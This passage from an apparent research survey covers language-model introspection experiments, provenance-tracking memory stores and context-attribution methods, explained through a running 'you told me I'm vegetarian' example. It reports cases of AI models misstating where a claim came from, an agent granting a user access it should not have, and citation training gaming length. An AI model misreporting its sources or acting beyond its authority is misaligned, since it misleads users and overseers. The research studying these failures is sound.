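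The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected that something was unusual and then made up what it was.

Three further experiments support this. When the researchers had the model say the concept word before the test began, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, while detection rose by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply started, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones appeared later, after about 43 words at one layer. The model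 seems to produce the right word because the continuing injection pushes it toward that word.

Even the detection results need careful interpretation, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said in 29% of its answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The researchers still think it detected something, because it reported its own injections more often than it gave these answers. In an earlier version of the paper, they interpreted the results of the questions about another model differently, but they later concluded that their analysis had been incomplete.

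Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain word and had to mention it. The model could answer that nothing had happened, that someone had injected a thought, or that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one wording of the question.

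| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model was almost as likely to report a manipulated prompt as an injected thought. Its answers were still somewhat informative, because it reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. When the prompt was manipulated, the model answered "nothing" more than half the time, even though it could have detected the manipulation without introspection by reading the repeated sentences about the same word in its prompt.

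When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", it reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt. Neither option allowed it to identify the prompt as the cause. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test does not establish introspection, but they don't conclude that models are incapable of it.

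They also distinguish introspection from source monitoring. A model could represent its internal state without identifying where that state came from. It could also identify a source correctly by reacting to some telltale feature, just as a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. An assistant that correctly says "you told me" might therefore not be introspecting, though this may not matter to the user.

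### How models detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. It describes two kinds of feature, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts from the model. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carriers" each respond to some kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the main gates to their undisturbed level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

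This helps answer the objection that some concepts merely push the model toward "yes". If this were their only effect, the exact opposite direction should push it toward "no". The team took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, subtracted one from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection. The circuit is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's account, since naming the concept relied on largely different parts of the model. It is also compatible with the explanation that Singh and colleagues favor, because a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance detects irregularity.

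The ability to detect injections appeared late in training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published versions from several stages, the early versions reported injections at least as often when there were none as when there were. These false reports almost disappeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Later training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it can observe its own processing may therefore be partly a result of training.

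### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may fail to report a change to its computation even when its activations contain a clear sign of it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether someone had altered their computation. None did better than chance, although their activations contained the information needed to answer correctly.

Yes-or-no questions are a poor test of whether small models can report their internal states. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injecting a thought into Llama-3.1-8B's activations made it more likely to answer yes when asked whether it had detected one, but also when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The researchers therefore used a different task,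 in which they altered the activations for one sentence in a numbered list and the model had to identify which one, so a general bias toward "yes" couldn't help.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave this task to OLMo 3 32B at several points in its training. The prompt contained nine short sentences and explained that one or more might have been "altered from the inside". For every token of one sentence, the software changed the activations as follows:

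altered activation = original activation + α × r × v

Here v is a vector of length 1, r is the typical size of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength, so at a strength of 4 the added vector is four times as large as a typical activation. A linear probe then used the activations just before the model answered to predict which sentence had been altered. Chance accuracy is one in nine, or 11.1%.

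| Stage of training | Layer of the change | Probe correct | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the altered sentence's location was easy to read from the activations, but the model could not report it. The base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, usually could. This is consistent with Macar and colleagues' findings, because choosing the altered sentence is a different task from judging whether anything was altered.

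The last two rows come from the same model, so a poor result at one layer does not show that a model lacks the ability. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the probe learned from 288 labeled examples and the model had none. Rubin and colleagues chose the settings for the first two rows after seeing the results of a wider search.

Before the network was trained, the probe still identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control probe with shuffled labels. A separate experiment used three networks with random weights, doubled the strength of the alteration, and left out the instructions and the question. A probe scored 31.5% just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens of text. Even with random weights, attention apparently passes along enough of a large disturbance to show where it began. Blocking attention from the altered sentence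 stopped the disturbance from reaching later tokens.

An untrained network has no knowledge of itself, so a readable trace in its activations is not evidence of self-knowledge. A trained model could learn to identify the altered sentence by detecting the same kind of trace, but it might still be unable to explain its reasoning or judge whether an answer was a guess. Rubin and colleagues also did not show that the model uses the features their probe reads.

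### Training models to report on themselves

Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models to identify which one of ten sentences had been altered in the model's internal representations. Training rewarded the model for giving the correct sentence number. The table shows accuracy averaged over many layers and alteration strengths, where chance is 10%.

| Model | Before training | After training |
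|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Before training, the two larger models already scored 100% at their best combination of layer and strength, so training mainly widened the range of changes they could locate. The smallest model had never scored above 15.4% before training, but reached 100% at its best after training. Varying the layer during training was important, since the smallest model averaged only 28.2% when the layer was fixed.

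Evidence that the skill carries over to other tasks is weaker. The team also asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a question absent from the training. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% at best, barely above the 50% expected by chance, though it reached 100% in some settings. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the training would help with anything other than artificial injections.

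An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, is closer to an assistant's normal work. The team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as between condos, for 100 imaginary people. Each person weighted five attributes differently, and the training data included example choices but never the weights. When the models were asked afterwards how much each attribute mattered, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually explained their choices. Training the models on accurate answers raised these correlations to about 0.75 for people whose weights they had not practiced reporting.

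Such training might teach an assistant to report that it tends to infer a diet from restaurant requests, but it might not help the assistant say whether it had done so in a particular reply. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have learned facts about their own preferences, which they could recall without observing themselves make a decision.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report internal events that occur during every normal reply. For example, some models have layers made up of many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping asked which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. The answer does not appear in the text, but the software running the model can look it up. The models learned to answer many such questions, including some about how uncertain they had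 been about the next token, with little loss of other abilities. They could not learn to report how much of the work went to the highest-ranked expert.

Geiping took the correct answers from the model's own processing at each step of training. Training changes the model, so answers collected beforehand soon become wrong. A model can match outdated answers only by learning which words usually go with which expert, which would be guessing from the text.

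One result suggests that some guessing remained. Tiny rounding differences sometimes send the same word in the same text to a different expert. When two experts were nearly tied, the trained model usually named one of them, but its reports of which one it had used were no more accurate than chance. This is the purest test of a report about an internal state because the text is identical in both cases. But in another test, Geiping forced a switch to a different expert, and the best models usually named the new one more often than chance, so the text can't explain all of their success.

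### Asking "did I tell you that, or did you guess?"

None of these experiments asked a model where a claim about its user came from, and there is reason to doubt that success in them would carry over to that question. Models that detect an injected concept seem to react to its abnormality. But models routinely make inferences such as concluding that a user who cooks lentils is vegetarian, so a mechanism that detects abnormalities would not flag them.

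The check that Lindsey proposes for prefilled words would not help much either. In a discussion of dinner, the model would expect the word "vegetarian" to come up whether the user had said "I'm vegetarian" or had only asked for a vegetarian restaurant. In both cases the model could correctly say that it had meant to write the word, but that would not show whether the user had said they were vegetarian.

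The same check could even mislead a model about a stored inference. The model disowned "bread" when it found no sign of having planned the word. If a model stores a guess about a user in March, its internal states in a June conversation contain no trace of making that guess. It might take this absence as a sign that the claim came from outside, and conclude that the user supplied it.

The user's question also leaves out the option that the assistant has a note but does not know where it came from, which is often the right answer. Gemma's results show what can happen when the true explanation is not among the options. Adding this option is worthwhile, but Llama-3.1-70B's answers show that a model may still choose badly among three.

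If the original conversation is available, a better request is "quote the message where I said that". The model then has to search the text, which does not require introspection, and the user can check the quotation against what they wrote. If the model produces only the restaurant request, this in effect shows that it guessed, even if its own account differs.

When a user has both stated a diet and asked for lentil recipes, a quotation from the conversation does not show which one the model relied on. The model's own account is weak evidence of this, and a more direct test would be to delete the statement and ask the model again.

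## Memory stores that keep evidence apart from inference

An assistant can quote the message behind a claim only if its memory system has kept that message and can trace the claim back to it. Several memory stores from 2026 keep the user's words unchanged, store a model's conclusions separately, and link those conclusions to the user's words.

### Provenance-role collapse

Jin and colleagues designed one such store, MEMIR, to prevent an error they call provenance-role collapse. A model that reads plain-text memory may merge separate pieces of information, such as a request and a conclusion drawn from it, or split one thing into several. In the paper's example, a user's friend Joanna mentions a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work. A model asked how many screenplays she has written may count the same one twice. Only the merging error affects whether "you told me" is true, but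 avoiding either error can raise a system's benchmark scores.

MEMIR builds its memory in four steps:

1. Software groups the conversation into pages and divides each page into spans, which hold the exact words.
2. A model marks cues in the spans, such as names, times and events. Cues help with searching but never count as facts.
3. A model writes claims, which are the only items that count as facts.
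4. Each claim has to cite between one and three spans.

In the paper's notation, the last requirement is ∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S, where sup(x) is the evidence cited for an item x and S is the set of all spans. Each item must cite at least one span and can cite only spans. A claim can't cite another claim, so one stored guess can't directly serve as evidence for another.

To answer a question, the software searches the store by shared words and by meaning. Each match counts toward the claims linked to it, and the software discards any match that has no claim. It then adds up the matches:

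strength of a claim = sum of 1 ÷ (k + rank) over all its matches

Here rank is a match's position in one list of search results, and k is a constant that keeps the first few places from dominating. After further ranking, a language model selects a handful of claims. The model that writes the answer receives each claim with its evidence, any relevant times, and a note on whether the claim answers the question directly or only helps to interpret another claim. It is instructed to reply "insufficient evidence" if the claims don't settle the question.

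### The restaurant request in MEMIR

Suppose the user wrote in March, "Find a vegetarian restaurant for dinner with my sister on Friday", and the model that writes the claims misinterprets it. The store might then contain the following.

| Item | Content | Would it reveal the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Span | The whole request, word for word | Yes, if the reader compares it with the claim |
| Name cue | "vegetarian restaurant" | Partly, since it describes a restaurant and not a person |
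| Time cue | "Friday" | Partly, since it suggests a single occasion |
| Claim | "The user is vegetarian" | No |
| Note on the claim's role | "direct" | No |

In June, the model would receive the request along with the claim. It could then do better than chance at telling this user from one who stated a diet, which it could not do from the claim alone.

However, the false claim satisfies MEMIR's rule, which requires a link to a span but doesn't require the span to support the claim. The paper's prompts tell the writing model not to invent details, but they include no separate step that compares a finished claim with its evidence. The search score doesn't make that comparison either. If k is 60, a claim that comes first in two lists of results has a strength of about 0.033, which rises to about 0.049 if its span comes third in another list. In a search about vegetarian cooking, the restaurant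 request would match on the word "vegetarian" and move the false claim up the list.

One instruction in the prompt might even encourage the error. The writing model must avoid claims whose main verb is "said", "asked" or "shared", and either write the underlying fact instead or leave it out. The model could follow this correctly by writing "The user planned a Friday dinner at a vegetarian restaurant with their sister", but it could also turn "asked for a vegetarian restaurant" into "is vegetarian". The instruction makes sense for a system that answers questions about people's lives, but it removes the verb that shows how the system got the information, so that detail is preserved only in the span.

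The loop that Khemani describes could also arise here, because the dialogue includes the assistant's remarks. If the assistant said "since you told me you are vegetarian" and that became a span, a new claim could cite it as word-for-word evidence. The writing model's prompt has no instruction to prefer the user's messages, so to catch the error, someone would have to notice who was speaking.

### What MEMIR's scores measure

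Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on two sets of questions about long conversations. One of them, BEAM-100K, has 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each and 400 questions in ten categories. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, MEMIR led in all ten categories and averaged 48.26, compared with 40.68 for the next best system, SimpleMem.

Abstention is the category closest to honesty about sources. The conversation doesn't contain the answer to these questions, and the model should say so. MEMIR scored 37.5, and the next best system scored 25.0. If the categories are equal in size, that is 15 correct answers out of 40 compared with 10, a lead of about five questions. MEMIR failed on most of these questions despite the instruction to reply "insufficient evidence". It scored 40.0 with the larger GPT-4.1 and between 10.0 and 17.5 with three smaller open models.

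The other set, LoCoMo, has 1,540 questions about ten conversations. The table shows the share of answers that a grading model accepted, again with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Type of question | MEMIR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| Several facts combined | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| Dates and order of events | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| Open-domain | 61.9% | 60.4% |

Four systems beat MEMIR on questions that combine several facts. It also came second on one measure of word overlap with the reference answer, for both these questions and open-domain ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that MEMIR organizes evidence better but leaves complex reasoning to the model that writes the answer.

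The team also removed parts of MEMIR one at a time. Without claims, the model had to answer from raw spans or pages, which, according to the paper, made it easier to confuse a relevant passage with an established fact. Without cues, it had more trouble with names and dates. Another version let search results reach the model without going through a claim, and the last flattened each group of claims and evidence into loose text.

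None of these versions kept the claims but hid the spans of the user's words from the model that wrote the answer, so the results don't show whether the spans themselves help. The improvement might come mostly from well-written claims and better searching. The scores also don't measure false attribution, since an assistant that correctly answers "vegetarian" gets full credit even if it adds "as you told me" when the user never said so.

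### Eywa's checks on new facts

Some of the checking that MEMIR lacks is part of Eywa, a store described by Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*. Its principle is "evidence before belief". The software first saves the user's message, with the speaker's role and the time, in a row that later steps can't rewrite. Simple rules mark dates, amounts, names, quotations and similar details. Only then does a model propose facts, and each one has to pass four tests:

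1. It shares enough wording with the source message.
2. Any exact values, such as dates or prices, match the source.
3. The person or thing it describes appears in the source or is already known.
4. It preserves any negation or uncertainty.

In an audit of 143 samples, these tests rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly for too little shared wording or for invented values. But 67.4% of the proposed facts contained no exact value to check. "User is vegetarian" would probably pass all four tests. It contains no exact value, it shares its most distinctive word with the restaurant request, it describes a known user, and the request contains no negation or doubt. A test of shared wording can't detect that "vegetarian" described the restaurant in the request but describes the user in the proposed fact.

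Eywa can store facts in two forms, which preserve different amounts of information about where a fact came from. A canonical fact is a lasting description, such as "Alice prefers dark mode". An observation describes an event, such as "Alice mentioned going to a pride parade on July 3, 2023". The observation keeps the verb "mentioned", which MEMIR's prompt discourages. Joshi recommends using both forms where recall matters most.

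Eywa usually gives the answering model the compact facts and shows the full evidence mainly in audits. It also gives the model separate instructions on how much to infer. In "strict" mode the model may answer only from direct evidence, while in "balanced" mode it may also draw clear implications from its memories. Strict mode wouldn't catch the error in the example, because the record "User is vegetarian" looks like direct evidence.

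With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the memories and answering, Eywa got 90.19% of the LoCoMo questions right. It also averaged 81.45% on the BEAM test, but this can't be compared with MEMIR's 48.26 because Joshi used 700 questions about 35 conversations, a different scoring method and a stronger model.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the memories. Qwen3 32B answered 69.1% of the LoCoMo questions correctly from its own memories and 79.7% from memories written by Sonnet. Like MEMIR's tests, these don't isolate the value of keeping evidence, because Joshi doesn't report results for Eywa with parts removed.

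### Origin labels, histories and lineage

Agent Zero Memory, Zhu and Wu's store that labels every item with its origin, goes further than MEMIR and Eywa by including a label for inferred items. It also has a section for lasting facts, which a fixed procedure rather than a model copies from the user's own notes. An assistant could fairly say "you told me" about those facts, but the section can contain only what the user has chosen to write down.

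Zhu and Wu add a rule they call a citation lock. The model may cite only items it has opened, and every statement in its answer needs support from a cited item. They say this makes fabrication structurally impossible. The software enforces the first half, because the model has no way to cite an item it hasn't opened. The second half depends on judging what a text supports, and models can get that wrong, as the experiments with planted words showed. The lock also doesn't require the wording of a reply to match the origin label. A model could open an item labeled "inferred", cite it correctly and still begin its reply with "you told me". The system scored 93.60% on LoCoMo and 95.60% on LongMemEval, a similar test, but neither score measures what the labels contribute.

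*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) focuses on identifying which of several values is current. Its store, P-Mem, keeps each observation with its source and time, and links it to the values it supports. When a new value replaces an old one, P-Mem keeps the old one and marks it with a label such as "superseded" or "contradicted". If the user says in July, "I'm not vegetarian, my sister is," P-Mem could mark the value "vegetarian" as contradicted and keep the restaurant request that led to it, so someone could later find out how the mistake arose.

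This history makes errors reversible. In 140 simulated cases, an incorrect update replaced an object's location, and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original location. P-Mem restored the original every time it had recorded the incorrect update, while a version that deleted old values never did. But P-Mem also adds any new message that agrees with the current value as further support, so a second request for a vegetarian restaurant might strengthen a guess that the user is vegetarian. By default, the model that answers reads only something like "diet = vegetarian", with the evidence available on request.

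The company Zep (2026) describes its own commercial store, which keeps each message or document word for word as an "episode" and attaches to every fact a list of the episodes that produced, repeated or contradicted it. The list survives when the software merges two names for the same person. In the company's example, the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy" comes from a medical record, a laboratory report and a remark the patient typed in a chat. The sentence is the same whichever source it came from, but a doctor might not trust the three equally.

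Zep lets the developer decide what evidence is enough to trust a fact. A developer may accept one unverified source for an allergy warning but require every source to be verified for a record of consent. The links also allow more thorough deletion than in Claude's newer memory, where a claim can remain after the conversation it came from is deleted. When a user deletes an episode, Zep removes the facts that no other episode supports, though it doesn't rewrite existing summaries. The company's account includes no measurements of the links' accuracy.

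| Store | What it keeps with a claim | What it leaves to a model |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIR | One to three exact spans | Writing the claim, choosing the spans, noticing a mismatch |
| Eywa | A link to the saved message | Proposing the fact, deciding how much to infer from it |
| Agent Zero Memory | An origin label, a time and a pointer to the evidence | Extracting events, judging whether a cited item supports the answer |
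| P-Mem | Supporting observations and earlier values | Extracting the value, deciding whether a message confirms or replaces it |
| Zep | A list of episodes and the dates when the fact held | Deriving the fact (the developer decides which sources to trust) |

Links of this kind can also help users directly. Monteiro and colleagues gave ChatGPT users an interface that showed what a model had inferred about them and the messages behind each inference, so that users could compare the two themselves.

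### How often the writing model loses the source

All five stores rely on a model to turn conversation into claims. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this step loses the source of a claim. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant that can use tools. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a piece of information; in the other, it comes only from elsewhere, such as the assistant's suggestion or a document returned by a tool, and the user never adopts it. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products.

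In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some of the unadopted information with more authority than its source had. In the remaining combination, it stored none of that information. On average, the models left out 74.0% of it, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored 8.2% with its limits intact. When a model stored something the user had never adopted, it therefore misrepresented the source about two-thirds of the time.

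More detailed instructions reduced the share of information stored with too much authority. The share was 55.8% when Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the information in question, and 9.9% when the instructions also asked for the speaker, any uncertainty and any sign of the user's agreement. A developer could add such instructions to an existing product without building a new kind of store.

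### Whether models heed provenance labels

A correct label is useful only if the model that reads it takes it into account. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stored claim and a task that depended on it. The model was supposed to act on the claim if it came from the user and hold back if it didn't. The table shows averages for the seven models, with d′ calculated from those averages.

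| What the model read | Acted when the user had stated it | Acted when the user had not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 49.4% | 50.3% | −0.02 |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.1% | 26.2% | 0.0 |
| The claim in wording that mentions its source | 53.6% | 40.5% | 0.3 |
| The claim with a correct label | 53.9% | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| Both the wording and the label | 53.9% | 2.7% | 2.0 |

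The first row confirms that a model cannot tell from a bare record whether a claim was stated or inferred. The warning made models act less often on every claim, and the general caution in LangChain's prompt has the same weakness. Mentioning the source in ordinary wording, the form closest to a stored sentence such as "the assistant suggested that the user is vegetarian", helped only a little. Explicit labels worked far better, except with GPT-5.4 mini, which still acted wrongly in 33.1% of cases with the label alone.

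The labels may have worked because of their wording. "Authorized", "Attested" and "Unendorsed" indicate what a model may do with a claim as much as where the claim came from. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) suggests that models pay much less attention to plain source information. It examined the written reasoning of models that answered from retrieved passages with extra information attached. When the prompt told the models to use this information, their reasoning mentioned confidence ratings in 70% of cases, up from 14%. It mentioned provenance in only 3%, even though the prompt asked for the provenance of each claim. Models can use information without mentioning it, so they may have used provenance more often than this.

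Expressing doubt in a stored memory may matter more than naming its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a memory product that turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". An agent then gave Alice access she shouldn't have had. The agent responded to how certain the stored statement sounded, and granted access equally often whether the statement named no source, an ordinary one or a forged official one. For an assistant, "may be vegetarian" could therefore be a more effective record than "vegetarian (source: conversation in March)", even though the second includes the source.

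Labels can also lose their effect when other text contradicts the labeled records. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a pilot in which one small model answered 45 of 64 yes-or-no questions correctly from labeled records. When the pilot added five summaries that contradicted the records, the model answered 32 correctly, which is what guessing would achieve. When software removed the summaries before the model could read them, the score stayed at 45. But the model was unreliable to begin with, since swapping the letters of the two answer options changed its answer in 19 of 32 cases.

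Zhan and colleagues tested automatic labels by having a model write memories, label them and later act on them. With the labels, wrong actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the number of correct actions hardly changed. A model picked the message that best supported each memory, and software assigned the label according to who had sent that message. If the user had sent it, the label was always "Authorized".

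That method would fail in the vegetarian example. The best evidence for "User is vegetarian" is the restaurant request, which the user sent, so the guess would be labeled "Authorized". The benchmark wouldn't reveal this failure, because its misleading cases concern information from sources other than the user. It has no cases where a model inferred too much from the user's own words.

### Scoring "you told me"

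Zhan and colleagues' benchmark scores actions, and an assistant could act correctly on a memory while describing its source wrongly. Other tests come closer to scoring the description. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant rejects invented memories in questions such as "Do you remember when I told you about...". The false claim there is the user's, whereas in the vegetarian example it is the assistant's. Afendulev and colleagues had models name the source of their own answers, but the only options were the context and the model's own knowledge, which doesn't separate a stored guess from a stored statement.

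He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose checking an assistant's statements about a user before the user reads them. Software would extract each statement from the draft reply, look for evidence in the memory store, and block or reword any statement that lacked enough evidence. The store would label each item by type, such as a report from the user or a model's interpretation, and an interpretation could never be relabeled as a report. Two records would count as independent evidence only if they came from different original sources, so an assistant's repeated remarks couldn't confirm each other. Under these rules, an assistant with no record of a user's diet could discuss cooking but couldn't assert that the user follows a particular diet.

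In 24 cases that He and Yu wrote by hand, their program blocked all 19 statements that it should have stopped and kept the five acceptable ones. A simpler rule that checked only source tags let through 18 of the 19. But the test didn't involve a language model. The cases were already in a structured form, and the program can't yet extract statements from ordinary text. He and Yu's proof that the method works also assumes that the software has extracted and classified everything correctly. In the vegetarian example, classification is the hard part, because someone or something has to recognize that asking for a restaurant isn't the same as stating one's diet.

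No published test appears to score whether an assistant correctly says "you told me" or "I inferred" about a stored claim. The paired conversations used by Zhan and colleagues would be easy to adapt for this. The user would state their diet in one conversation and only hint at it in the other, and both would produce the same record. When the user later asked for a recipe, the test would score whether the assistant correctly described how it learned about the diet.

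Such a test could present the record alone as a control, with a label, with the original message, or with both. Comparing the results for the label with those for the original message would show whether the model can recognize an inference without a label. Another version could pair the label "stated by the user" with the restaurant request to test whether the model relies on the label or the message.

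## Testing an answer's source by removing records

A memory store can link a claim to a message, but the link doesn't show whether the model relied on that message. If an assistant's context contains five records about food, any of them could have prompted the remark "you are vegetarian", or the model could have guessed from the recipe the user just asked for. To test whether a record mattered, researchers delete it from the context and measure how much less likely the remark becomes. This tests the causal part of citation faithfulness without asking the model to describe its own processing.

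### The effect of one record

Researchers call the simplest version leave-one-out attribution. The software keeps the words of the original statement and has the model compute their probability twice, with the record and without it:

score of record i = log p(statement | all records) − log p(statement | all records except i)

With natural logarithms, a record whose removal halves the statement's probability scores 0.69, and one whose removal changes nothing scores 0. A negative score means the record made the statement less likely, as "User ordered a steak" might. Long statements tend to have larger scores because the effects on their tokens add up. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which applies the test to the histories of AI agents, therefore averages the score over the tokens.

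Replies vary from run to run, so two fresh replies could differ for reasons unrelated to the record. Scoring how much the removal affects a fixed set of words avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to that wording. Without the record, the model might say "you don't eat meat" instead of "you are vegetarian", and the score for "you are vegetarian" would be high even though the claim had hardly changed.

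### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs an extra pass through the model for every record or sentence it tests. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of passes by removing many sentences at once:

1. Software divides the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. It makes several copies of the context and drops each source from each copy with probability ½.
3. For each copy, the model computes the probability p of the original statement. The software converts it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit.
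4. A linear model learns to predict these values from the sources present in each copy. Its weight for a source is that source's score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets many of the weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to k × log(d). In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

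The team tested ContextCite on summaries and answers by two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 copies, it matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared the effects that ContextCite predicted for random removals with the actual effects. The correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across three models and three datasets.

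ContextCite looks for the text that led to a statement, even if the text doesn't support it, so it can point to a passage that a model has misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the sentences ContextCite scored highest and asked whether its own answer was correct. The model judged its answers more accurately with these sentences than with the whole context.

The method can miss a source when one statement follows from an earlier one. In the paper's example, a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Removing the birth year from the context may not affect the second statement, because the reply already contains the year. If an assistant writes "since you are vegetarian" and then suggests a lasagne without meat, the test may likewise find no source for the suggestion. This is more likely with models that write out their reasoning before replying,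 because the reasoning may already repeat the record. The test therefore has to start where the claim first appears.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. For example, if a record reads "The user's sister is visiting. She is vegetarian," then without the first sentence, "she" could refer to the user.

### Two records that imply the same thing

In an invented example, an assistant has stored "User picks the vegetarian meal on flights" and "User asked for a week of dinners without meat or fish". Each record implies that the user is vegetarian.

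| Records in the context | Probability of "you are vegetarian" | Score of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | |
| Flight record removed | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Dinner record removed | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Both removed | 0.05 | 2.77 |

The test has to remove both records together to show that the statement depended on them, because either one is enough to produce it. Someone who saw only the middle two rows might conclude that the model had guessed without using its memory. A user who deleted one record would probably still get the same claim.

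Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the same problem in long documents, where the same number may appear in both a chart and the text. They first hid only the place a benchmark listed as the source, and then every place they had found that gave the fact. In four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers.

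The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides credit among the records in a group by averaging each record's effect over every order in which the records could be added. If the flight record is added first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.78, a gain of 0.73. If it is added second, it raises the probability by only 0.01, so its average is 0.37. The dinner record's average is 0.38, and the two averages add up to the whole rise of 0.75.

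ContextCite can also detect the pair, since some of its random copies drop both records. But its linear model adds up a separate effect for each record, so it can't represent that either record alone is enough. Fitted without LASSO to the four probabilities in the table, the model would predict about 0.56 with one record removed, far below the true values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn of this weakness. With five interchangeable records, a random copy has a 1 in 32 chance of dropping all of them, so there is about a 36% chance that none of 32 copies would.

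Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite split credit between copies of a fact. When a fact had a copy elsewhere, the listed source scored about a third as high as sources without copies.

Some records matter only in combination. *TracLLM* (2025) describes two texts that together imply "Alice is taller than Charlie", though neither does alone. An assistant might combine "User eats the same dinners as their sister" with "User's sister is vegetarian". Removing either record would undermine the conclusion, so leave-one-out would detect both. But their scores could add up to more than the effect of removing both.

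### Training a model's own citations

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to improve the citations that a model writes itself. For a statement that cites a set of sentences E, the reward is:

reward = log p(statement | only E) − log p(statement | everything except E)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. In the invented example, the reward is 2.77 for citing both records and almost zero for citing either one alone. We can therefore use the reward to identify the pair if the model proposes citing both.

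The team started with LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite sentences. For each statement, the model generated ten possible citations, many of them duplicates, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. The team then trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. The citation score combines how fully the cited sentences support each statement with how few irrelevant sentences the model cites.

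| Method | Citation score |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing among ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing among ten | 79.1 |

ContextCite scored 68.9 with 256 removals, though it worked on replies from a different model. Training hardly changed the accuracy of the answers.

The model could also learn to make its citations longer as a shortcut, because the improved citations tended to be slightly longer. Without a correction for length, training nearly doubled the average citation length, and the score on one dataset fell below its level before training. The team fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citation in each pair.

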